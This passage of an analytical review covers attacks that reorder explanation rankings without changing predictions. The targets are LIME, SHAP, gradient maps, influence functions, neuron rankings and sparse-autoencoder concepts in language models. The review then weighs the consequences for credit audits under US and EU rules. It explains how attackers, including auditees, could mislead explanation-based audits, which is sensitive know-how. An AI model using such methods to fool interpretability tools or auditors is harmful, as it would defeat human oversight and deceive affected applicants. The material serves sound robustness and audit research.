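Burger and colleagues attribute the near-100% success under Kendall's tau to LIME's instability and call the measure useless for this purpose. The companion paper's figures fit that explanation, since its successful attacks on the symptom descriptions replaced only 4% to 6% of the words, or one or two words per text. A direct test would apply the same thresholds to repeated LIME runs on unchanged texts, but neither paper reports one.

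The formula for Kendall's tau probably also contributes to this result. Both papers describe it as a count of swapped pairs, which is how Kendall's correlation works, but the formula they print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the last word of a five-word list moves to the front, every position has a different word and the similarity is 0, although six of the ten pairs are still in order. If the experiments used the printed formula, one new word near the top could bring the similarity close to zero, and the result does not apply to Kendall's correlation.

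The Jaccard index has a different fault. It compares whole lists and counts every replaced word as a difference, so replacing a third of the words lowers the similarity to 50% even if the rest of the explanation is stable. To correct for this, Burger and colleagues give partial credit when a word's replacement has a similar meaning. At the 50% threshold, this lowered the success rate under Jaccard from 88% to 0% on the gender-bias texts and from 98% to 8% on the symptoms. The success rate under RBO with $p = 0.5$ didn't change on either dataset.

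The correction may overstate similarity, because the word vectors it uses give even unrelated words some similarity. But the RBO results don't depend much on the correction, and they make LIME look more robust than the rates near 100% do. With $p = 0.5$, the attack reached 30% similarity on only 12% of the gender-bias texts and 6% of the symptom descriptions.

One example shows why most attacks fall short. In a text where a patient describes headaches, LIME gave the word "headaches" a score of 2.80 and the next word, "sensitivity", only 0.30. After seven replacements, the text contained the phrase "strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers", but "headaches" still ranked first. Further down the ranking, where the original scores were within a few hundredths of each other, "sound" fell from fifth place to tenth and "vomiting" from sixth to eighteenth. As with gradients, an attacker can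 reorder nearly tied words much more easily than displace a word with a large lead.

### Attacking an image explanation without the weights

An attacker may lack gradients even when the explainer uses them. A company might run integrated gradients on its own servers and show customers only the prediction and the map. *eXIAA*, from November 2025, is an attack for this situation that makes a single change to the image, without a search.

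The attacker blends the top pixels of an image from the model's second most likely class into the original. The second image is one that the model assigns to that class with high confidence, and the explainer's map of it determines which pixel values to use:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\bar{x}$ is the second one, and $\alpha$ is the second image's weight. All other pixel values stay the same. The idea is that features of the runner-up class, the one the model ranked second, will disturb the explanation most. In a test on CIFAR-10, images from the runner-up class always worked at least as well as images from the other classes did on average.

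The table gives the total change in the scores on ImageNet photographs, as a percentage of the original total, with $\alpha = 0.06$ and the top 10% of the positive pixel values. The figures in brackets are for Gaussian noise. The total change can grow without any pixel leaving the top of the list. None of the three explainers is query-only. DeepLIFT SHAP, for example, uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values.

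| Explainer | ResNet-18 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 61% (52%) | 75% (41%) |
| Integrated gradients | 58% (54%) | 62% (25%) |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% (50%) | 109% (56%) |

On the vision transformer ViT-B16, the attack changed the scores about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it changed them only slightly more than noise did, and sometimes less when the changes to the image were weaker. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and 1% of the pixel values, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP scores by 15% and the attack changed them by 12%.

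The comparison with noise also favours the attack somewhat, because the noisy images were closer to the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity. Part of the attack's advantage may therefore come from changing the image more. The model's confidence in its prediction changed by about 2 percentage points at these settings, and by more than 10 at some of the strongest settings.

### SHAP rankings in tables

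Security analysts use SHAP to decide how to respond to alerts, which are usually based on tabular data. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured how SHAP explanations drift under ordinary adversarial attacks on classifiers for phishing links and network intrusions. These attacks try to make the classifier wrong, rather than holding its label fixed.

One of the attacks left most labels unchanged by accident. It estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time and comparing the model's outputs. This fails on XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds. Most of the estimated gradients are zero, so the attack moves the input almost at random. Averaged over perturbation budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing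 data was 98.0%, compared with 98.1% without an attack. Its accuracy fell by less than three points on two of the other three datasets. The SHAP values still changed, and Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still mislead the analyst.

For the top of a ranking, the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The changes were close to random noise, nobody chose them to displace important features, and the averages include inputs whose label did change. The study also reports no ranks. Its stability index compares the average drift over all budgets with the drift at the largest one:

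$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\text{average drift over all budgets}}{\text{drift at the largest budget}}$$

The index is 0.5 if the drift grows in proportion to the budget, however large the drift is, and close to 0 if nearly all of it appears at the smallest budget. XGBoost's low value on the phishing data (0.11, compared with 0.29 for a random forest) therefore means that much of the drift in its explanations appears at small budgets, but the drift is not necessarily large. On one dataset of encrypted traffic, a different attack gave XGBoost the better index even though its SHAP values had drifted about ten times as much, a difference partly due to the two models' SHAP values being in different units. The study is evidence that small, nearly random changes can move SHAP values while most labels stay the same, but it does not show what a top-k attack could do to a SHAP ranking.

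A second network-security study, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025), does report how far each feature moves in the SHAP ranking under three standard attacks on the prediction. It also uses changes in the SHAP values to detect such attacks. But when an attack changes the prediction, a correct explanation should change too, so these shifts don't show that SHAP is fragile.

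Other attacks on SHAP rankings for tabular data require control over the model or the data that an auditor receives. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), a vendor changes the SHAP rank of a feature such as race by recoding it before training the model. In *The Unseen Hand* (2026), an attacker swaps protected identities between people with similar prediction scores, which makes a SHAP audit less likely to detect discrimination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an older method, which trains a discriminatory model to make nondiscriminatory predictions on the artificial inputs that LIME and kernel SHAP generate. An applicant who can change only their own loan application would instead have to search for a small change that reorders the SHAP scores, as with the lender's model.

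## Can rankings of training examples and learned concepts be attacked?

Instead of ranking input features, some explanations list the training examples that mattered most to a prediction, and others list the neurons or learned concepts that were most active. If the scores behind such a list depend on the input, an attacker can look for an input change that reorders the list without changing the prediction. Researchers have tested this much less than attacks on rankings of input features, and several of the studies change the model or its training data instead of the input.

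### Ranking training examples

A model learns to recognise sunflowers from labelled photographs, so one way to explain a prediction is to show the photographs that contributed most to it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, did this with influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how the loss on an input $x$ (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) would change if training had given slightly more weight to one training example $z_i$:

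$$\text{influence}(z_i, x) = \nabla_\theta L(x)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $H_\theta$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to those weights, not the inputs. A positive score means that upweighting $z_i$ in training would lower the loss on $x$. Some papers define the score with the opposite sign.

Only the first factor depends on $x$. The other two give a fixed list of numbers for each training example, so an attacker who can change only $x$ can affect only the first factor.

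A logistic regression with two features shows how such an attack works. Suppose that both weights are 1, that two training examples, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), belong to the class that the model predicts for $x$, and, for simplicity, that $H_\theta$ is the identity matrix. The influences of A and B are then proportional to $x \cdot A$ and $x \cdot B$. For $x = (1, 0.9)$ these products are 1 and 0.9, so A ranks first. For $x = (0.94, 0.96)$ they are 0.94 and 0.96, so B ranks first. The prediction is the same for both inputs because it depends only on the sum of the two features, which is 1.9 in each case. The ranking of training examples can therefore change even in a logistic regression, whose plain-gradient ranking of features never does.

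Ghorbani and colleagues' argument about the number of inputs, which they extend to influence functions, doesn't explain this reordering. In their formula, every component of $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ changes by the same proportion, so all the influences would too. A and B swap because $x$ also affects the gradient directly, which the formula leaves out.

### A single step on flower photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions in the same paper as saliency maps. Their attack lowers the summed influence of the three most influential training images. It needs one step instead of 300, because they replace the influence formula with a linear approximation around the current input, for which a single signed step of size $\epsilon$ is the best possible change:

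$$\delta = -\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{influence}(z_{(i)}, x)\Big)$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th most influential training image.

The attacked model was InceptionNet v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers. Its accuracy was 97.5%. Across 200 test images attacked with a budget of 8, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one example, the training images that most influenced a sunflower prediction originally showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, the most influential images were of pink and red roses, although the model was even more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

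Random noise did much less damage, lowering the rank correlation of the influences to 0.8 at a budget of about 10. Noise alone had displaced most of the top pixels in saliency maps, so the attacker's choice of direction seems to account for more of the effect on influence functions than on saliency maps.

Two unrelated lists of five images drawn from 1,000 would share almost nothing, so an overlap of 40% is far above chance. But the attack targeted only three images and took only one step, and a longer search might displace more. The formula also has no term to keep the label from changing. The result comes from one network, one two-class task and a single trained layer, so the evidence is limited compared with that for saliency maps, which researchers have attacked on many models and datasets.

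### When the attacker trains the model or supplies the data

Later work on training-data attribution considers attackers with a financial motive. If a company pays for data according to its influence on the model, higher-ranked data earns more.

In the setting of Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, the attacker trains the model and secretly works with a data seller. The data stay the same, but the attacker searches for weights close to the honest ones that move a chosen training example up the influence ranking. They tried this on 50 randomly chosen examples from each of three image collections:

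| Dataset | Honest model's accuracy | Moved to first place, accuracy within 3 points | Moved to first place, any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% |

Simply giving the chosen example more weight in training never moved it to first place.

A loss of three points is not negligible for accurate models. On Caltech-101, it would raise the error rate from 5.1% to 8.1%. The attack requires only that the two models have similar overall accuracy, whereas a top-k attack has to preserve the label of the particular input. The models were linear classifiers on features from a fixed network, so the success rates may not carry over to networks trained end to end.

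Yadav and colleagues also prove that no choice of weights can change the influence of certain training examples. In the logistic regression above, for instance, an example whose features are all zero has a gradient of zero, so its influence is zero whatever the weights are.

An attacker who only wants to disturb the ranking can multiply all of a linear model's weights by a constant, which is much easier. The model's predicted labels stay the same, but its confidence in each training example changes, and the influence scores depend on that confidence. When Yadav and colleagues used the disturbed scores to make a second model fairer, its fairness measure differed by up to 16% from the result with undisturbed scores.

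In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is a data supplier. For each test input, a fixed amount goes to the k training examples with the most influence on it, and the rest earn nothing. The supplier makes small changes to real data before handing them over. One method trains imitation models to estimate which changes would raise the supplier's share, and it increased the pay to between 200% and 456% of its original level. The other method needs only to query an earlier version of the model. Unusual examples tend to have more influence, so this method makes the supplier's data look unusual to the model, which increased the pay to between 185% and 643%. These attacks show that people can manipulate the top k places in a ranking of training data by changing what the model learns, but not that they can do so with a small change to a test input.

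### The most active neurons

The attack on input features also works on neurons. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet on retinal scans and ranked the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer by how active they were. On an undefended model, ERAttack, their attack on the margins, left 71.9% of the 50 most active neurons in the top 50, compared with 77.7% for the attack that maximises squared distance.

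Two random lists of 50 neurons would share about 10%, so the overlap under ERAttack, corrected for chance, is 0.69. That is about the same as for the input features of COMPAS, Bank and the BP brain networks. This suggests that neuron rankings are about as fragile as input-feature rankings, but one dataset isn't enough to settle the question.

Neurons are in one way easier to attack than gradient scores. A neuron's activation is a value the network computes rather than a slope, so the attacker needs only first derivatives and doesn't have to replace the ReLU units with smooth approximations. The attacker can also change the activations in many ways without changing the prediction. A ResNet computes its class scores as weighted sums of these 512 activations, so one neuron can become less active while another compensates.

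Researchers also use rankings to interpret individual neurons, often by looking at the images in a dataset that activate a neuron most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, found that someone who alters a model's weights can change which images those are. When they altered AlexNet, an older image classifier, pictures of other things replaced almost all of the top images for many neurons, while the model's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another test, pictures of goldfish became the top images for many neurons. The top images were harder to change in the early layers, which pick up edges and colours, than in the later ones.

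Most of the ordering below the top places changed less. Even in the AlexNet layer that changed most, Kendall's correlation between the old and new orderings of the images averaged 0.53. Nanfack and colleagues also checked the other common way to visualise a neuron, generating an artificial image that activates it strongly. These images hardly changed, but the attack didn't target them, so this doesn't show that they are robust.

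### Concepts inside a language model

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks that split the model's internal state into a much larger number of candidate concepts. If $h$ is the internal state, a list of numbers that the model computes at one layer, the autoencoder calculates

$$z = \phi(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

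The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible, so the few nonzero entries must hold most of the information. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate concept. Researchers label each concept by reading the texts that activate it most, and can then describe a new text by its most active concepts.

In some versions, called TopK autoencoders, $\phi$ keeps only the k highest scores, so the cutoff between ranks k and k+1 is part of the tool's computation as well as its display of results.

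In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single token (a word or part of a word) can change the list of active concepts. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3, two families of open language models from 2024, with autoencoders of 16,000 to 131,000 concepts. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and included news headlines and sentences with a positive tone. For each text, they replaced each token in turn, or added one at the end, and averaged the results.

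The token found by the search left only about 20% to 30% of the original top concepts on the list. For comparison, Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, which left 66% to 73%, so nearly a third of the list changed even without an attack. The attack switched off about 90% of the individual concepts they had selected, while the synonyms switched off none.

Two unrelated texts share roughly 20% to 30% overlap. Li and colleagues paired each text with an unrelated one and kept only pairs whose overlap was below 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma model). The attack therefore changed the list about as much as switching to a text on another subject would. Part of the remaining overlap probably comes from the instruction "The previous sentence is about", which the researchers added to the end of every text.

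This is weaker evidence than the attacks on input features provide, because the search did not require the model's output to stay the same. Li and colleagues ran two checks afterwards, but neither shows that the output was unchanged. They tested whether a simple classifier could still detect one broad property of each text, such as a positive tone, from the model's internal state, and it missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. They also read some of the model's own summaries of the texts, which rarely mentioned the new token but sometimes differed.

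The meaning of the text may also have changed. Li and colleagues assume that texts a few tokens apart have similar meanings, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and replacing one token in a five-token headline changes a fifth of the text. When the meaning changes, an accurate list of concepts should change too. A synonym roughly preserves the meaning, but the attack could use other words, so the gap between the two results isn't entirely due to the autoencoder's fragility.

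### Concepts that disappear in a paraphrase

Paraphrases avoid some of this problem because they are supposed to preserve the meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used language models to write texts similar to those that activate a given concept. Many easily interpreted concepts often failed to activate on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed that the texts resembled the originals. Across seven types of autoencoder, concepts were on average less reliable in larger autoencoders.

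Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They measured how often a concept that was active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase. Common concepts stayed active at least 95% of the time, but rare ones, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, did so only 58% to 65% of the time. To separate the size of the autoencoder from the number of concepts it keeps, they trained every combination of three sizes and three values of k. Size made little difference for rare concepts, while k made a large one:

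| Concepts kept (k) | Rare concepts still active in the paraphrase | Inputs with a margin below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

This may not contradict Tian and colleagues. Larger autoencoders also often keep more concepts, and they may contain more rare ones, which would lower the average even if no individual concept became less reliable.

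As with input features, the margin is a good guide to which items leave the list. Of the active concepts closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One concept, ranked 128th and only 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th even though the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content.

A concept can also switch off while it is still in the top k, because these autoencoders set negative scores to zero. With a large k, the k-th highest score is often negative, so a borderline concept's score can drop below zero before the concept leaves the top k. Small margins at the cutoff also don't predict which language models are most affected. In an autoencoder for Qwen2.5, 74% of inputs had a margin below 0.01, but rare concepts stayed active 93% of the time. Huang and colleagues compare margins only within a model, because score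 scales can differ between models.

It is also unclear whether the concepts should have survived paraphrasing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares concepts that reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start with concepts that don't. Those that don't reappear are more likely to respond to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. A concept that detects a particular spelling should switch off when a paraphrase removes that spelling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether people would have found the lost concepts meaningful.

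Their paraphrases measure ordinary variation because they did not search for the most damaging wording. An attacker who did could probably remove more concepts. They also averaged the internal states of all tokens in a text before measuring which concepts were active, although the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct single-token states. The percentages may therefore differ if the concepts are measured token by token.

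Huang and colleagues also tried to make the lists more stable by training the autoencoder so that a text's active concepts still rank above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the share of rare concepts that stayed active in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. It raised the share by only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5 and lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma 2.

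## What does this mean for audits that rely on explanations?

A top-k attack can mislead an auditor who reads explanations, because it leaves every prediction unchanged and the auditor rarely has the original input for comparison. The risk depends on who might carry out the attack and what else the auditor can examine. A lender that wants to hide a reason for its decision usually has easier ways than altering an applicant's data, and most applicants can't work out which alteration would help them.

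### Who might attack?

Baniecki and Biecek sort most attacks on explanations by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. In an audit, the attacker's identity also matters because it determines what they can change and what they might gain. In the table, the auditor could be a regulator, an outside examiner or a lender's own reviewer, and the auditee is the party whose model is examined.

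| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Could gain | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who submits the input, such as a loan applicant | Their own record | Usually just the decision and any reasons the lender gives | Reviewers overlook a false entry | A plausible record, with a decision and reasons that fit it |
| A data supplier, such as a credit bureau | The fields it supplies, for many people | Its own data, but rarely the model's weights | Fewer disputes about its data | Records that match the supplier's current files |
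| The auditee | The model, the explainer and the records it hands over | Everything about the system | A reason that might lead to a lawsuit stays off the list | Whatever the auditee discloses |

The gains from manipulating an explanation are hypothetical. If reviewers verify only the fields on the list of reasons, an applicant who has overstated their savings benefits when savings drops off it. A credit bureau might receive fewer disputes if lenders cited its data less often as the reason for a refusal. The bureau supplies information about the applicant, so it can change the input while the model stays fixed, whereas a supplier of training data changes the model.

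Testing the predictions doesn't reveal a top-k attack. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 loan applications so that the main reason given for each decision changes but the decision doesn't. The approval rate stays the same, and so does the difference between the approval rates of men and women. Running the model again on the stored applications reproduces every decision, because those applications already contain the attacker's changes. The attack therefore doesn't affect audits that check only whether the decisions are accurate or fair, but it can mislead audits that use explanations to find out why the model made those decisions.

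### A refused loan with a different reason

The lender's three-feature model can show how this might affect one applicant. As before, the model computes

$$S = x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_3 + 4\,x_3\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

and the lender approves the loan if S exceeds 1.5. Let $x_1$ be the applicant's credit record, $x_2$ their savings and $x_3$ the time they have lived at their current address, measured relative to the average. A typical successful applicant has the values (1, 1, 0) and a score of 1.9. This applicant has (0.7, 0.7, 0) and a score of 1.33, so the lender refuses.

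To find the reason, the lender uses Shapley values to divide the shortfall of 0.57 among the three features, replacing missing features with the typical applicant's values. The refusal letter names the feature with the largest share. Suppose the credit bureau supplies both the credit record and the length of residence, and reports the length of residence as 0.05 instead of 0.

| | Clean record | Altered record |
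|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.05) |
| Score S | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Decision | Refused | Refused |
| Contribution of credit record | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Contribution of savings | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Contribution of length of residence | 0 | +0.01 |
| Reason in the letter | Credit record | Savings |

The letter now gives savings as the reason, although neither the savings nor the credit record has changed. Any length of residence between 0.025 and 0.85 would have had the same effect, but above 0.85 the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant may respond by saving more and never check the credit record for errors.

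Such a small change was enough because the two reasons were nearly tied. On the clean record, the applicant could have reached the threshold by improving the credit record by about 0.17 or the savings by about 0.19, so "savings" is not bad advice. The harm is greater if the credit record contains a mistake, because the letter no longer gives the applicant a reason to look for it. If the letter had named the top two features, it would have given the same reasons for the clean and altered records.

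### The missing clean input

An auditor needs the top-k lists for both the clean input and the altered input to compute their overlap, but the auditor of this refusal has only the altered input. Running the explainer on it again gives the same answer, savings, and a second explainer may agree. For example, the plain gradient ranks the credit record first on the clean input (1 against 0.9 for savings) but savings first on the altered one (1.1 against 0.8 for the credit record), so the auditor sees nothing inconsistent in the file.

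Baniecki and Biecek describe combining several explainers as a defence, since an attack on one may have less effect on the others. In their example, the attack succeeded against the targeted explainer, but the average of three others was more resistant. This defence helps when an attack exploits a peculiarity of one explainer, but it doesn't help in the loan example, because a longer residence really does make savings count for more in that model.

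The auditor can still test whether the list of top features is stable by looking for similar records with a different list. If the auditor assumes that nobody has moved any field by more than 0.05, the clean record must lie within 0.05 of the stored one. If every record in that range has the same top features, which a certificate can prove for some models, then the clean record had them too. But in the loan example, the auditor would find that the reason changes when the length of residence falls below 0.025.

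This finding shows that an attack was possible, but not that one took place. An honest applicant whose true length of residence is 0.05 would have the same file. To show that somebody changed the record, the auditor needs another copy of the original data, such as the application form or an older file from the credit bureau.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It can't just tell the applicant that they failed to reach the required credit score, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The requirement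 remains in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, which the website last checked for updates on August 24, 2026.

The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. An applicant who receives four such reasons can't tell whether the fourth was far more important than the fifth or almost tied with it.

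The notice can still be accurate after an attack. In the loan example, the lender scored the altered record, and savings contributed most to that record's low score. The notice therefore describes what the lender did, even though the applicant's true record would have produced a different reason. But the CFPB also prohibits lenders from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. With contributions of −0.30 and −0.27, a lender would find it hard to argue that only one factor was a principal reason. Naming both would satisfy this requirement and defeat the attack. Longer lists have the same problem between the last reason included and the first one left off.

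The rule also gives lenders a choice that can change the list without any attack. A lender that uses a points-based scorecard may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The following numbers are invented:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
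|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit record | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Savings | 15 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

One method ranks credit record first, and the other ranks savings first. The CFPB accepts either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results.

A simple scorecard, however, prevents the attack on the refused loan. It adds up separate points for each factor, so changing the length of residence affects only that factor's shortfall and cannot reverse the order of credit record and savings. To reverse them, an attacker would have to change one of those two factors. Some refusals involve no ranking. For example, a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy has to disclose the bankruptcy as the reason.

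A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives the refused applicant some further protection. Lenders must disclose when they have based a decision even partly on outside information, such as a credit report. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. So even if an attack removed the applicant's credit record from the main reasons for the refusal, the applicant might still think to check it.

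### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

European law has a broader right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, when a decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. The organisation using the system, here the lender, has to provide the explanation. Article 86 doesn't set a number of elements or require a ranking, but a lender could choose to use the top features from an explainer.

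It is unclear whether people can already rely on Article 86. The guide gives a start date of 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left Article 86 unchanged. For uses such as loan assessment, the postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 except for certain listed parts, which don't include Article 86.

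Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists the high-risk uses and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. The timetable doesn't settle which of them is right. The lender may also lack the information it needs for an explanation, because the developer's duty to supply instructions for use has been postponed too.

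Even after December 2027, many lenders may be exempt. As amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption includes Article 86, so a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged would not have to provide the explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

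### Would anyone need a top-k attack?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations can fail even if nobody attacks them. Their main example is a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. The bank has no interest in giving an explanation that helps the customer's case, and it can choose among many plausible explainers and settings. A complicated model has no single true explanation against which to check the bank's choice.

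The choice of explainer can change how credit is divided among features. One example applied four explainers to the same model and the same person from the Adult census data. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of the 12 features. A method based on DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the decision, gave the most credit to the ninth. The comparison data can matter just as much. In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing an individual with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

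The choice of model also affects the explanation, even when the predictions are nearly the same. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a person who received the same prediction from both. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

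These examples show that a lender may be able to obtain a more convenient list of reasons without altering anyone's data, though most concern individual cases and so don't show how often explainers disagree. An auditee who controls the model can also influence its explanations directly and may not need an input attack.

An auditor can remove some of this freedom by fixing the model, explainer, settings and comparison data before the audit begins. Altering the records then becomes more attractive to the auditee, who has fewer other ways to influence the explanations. A top-k attack is therefore a more realistic concern in a strict audit that still relies on the auditee for the records than in a loose one that lets the auditee choose another explainer.

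An applicant's main obstacle is access to the model. Applicants rarely have its weights, so they would probably need a query-only attack. The small search on SHAP described earlier tried six changes to the input. If each change required a new application, the search could take months, because a US lender has 30 days to respond to a completed application. The response might list a few reasons without scores, and Regulation B requires reasons only for refusals and other adverse decisions. An applicant could instead search on a similar model and hope that the change also works on the lender's, as some image changes did between CLIP models. A refused applicant also has little reason to change the explanation if the refusal stands.

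All the attacks described so far took place in experiments, not against a working lender or in a real audit. Baniecki and Biecek call the manipulation of explanations a real threat in sensitive applications, such as systems that help judges decide on bail, but they cite research rather than an incident. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried a top-k attack, because a successful one would leave the decision unchanged and the auditor would usually have no clean input that could reveal it.

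### What could an auditor do with more access?

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query a model to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by using an independent dataset to compare decisions for different groups. This is good advice for an audit of discrimination, and a top-k attack on the lender's records can't affect these tests. But the tests don't give refused applicants the reasons for their refusals, which Regulation B requires. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may resemble some explainers, but they care that the examiner, not the lender, designs and runs them.

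Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights, gradients and internal activations, and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to information about the system's development and use, such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

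With access to the weights, an auditor could run a top-k attack on each record and see how many of the listed reasons a small change could displace. But the weights contain no copy of an applicant's original record, so the auditor would also need the original applications, or independent copies of them, to know the clean input. Access to those records is closest to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, although their examples focus on how developers build and test systems.

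Auditors can also avoid the missing-input problem by writing their own test applications. Because they know the clean input, they can change it slightly and compute the top-k overlap between the two explanations. This measures how stable the lender's explanations are in general, but it can't show whether a particular applicant received the right reasons. The results also depend on which applications the auditor writes. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows about the tests in advance can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying problem.

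They also argue that white-box access leads to better explanations, partly because it allows gradient-based methods. Top-k attacks limit this benefit because they can manipulate gradient-based explanations too. An auditor with full access to the model can still get a misleading list if somebody has altered the input, but can use the gradients to test how easily the list changes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that query results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. It also argues that black-box tests work the same way for any type of model and carry less risk than tests that need deeper access. Query results are faithful only if the auditor queries the same system that the lender uses for its customers. If so, tests of the decisions provide evidence that doesn't rely on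 any explanation. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access, but auditing the reasons for individual refusals seems to require it.

Developers may object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that hides the weights, or having them work at the developer's premises. They compare on-site work to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. An auditor running a top-k search through the interface would need the attribution and its derivatives, but not the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that some kinds of internal information can let an outsider reconstruct a model, so the developer would need a way to object to particular requests.

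### Audits of language models

Casper and colleagues write that, as of January 2024, the publicly known external audits of the most advanced AI systems had mainly studied how the systems responded to different inputs. An auditor who reads only a language model's answers has no attribution that a top-k attack could change. The auditor could ask the model to explain its answer, but Casper and colleagues point out that such explanations tend not to reflect how the model reached the answer.

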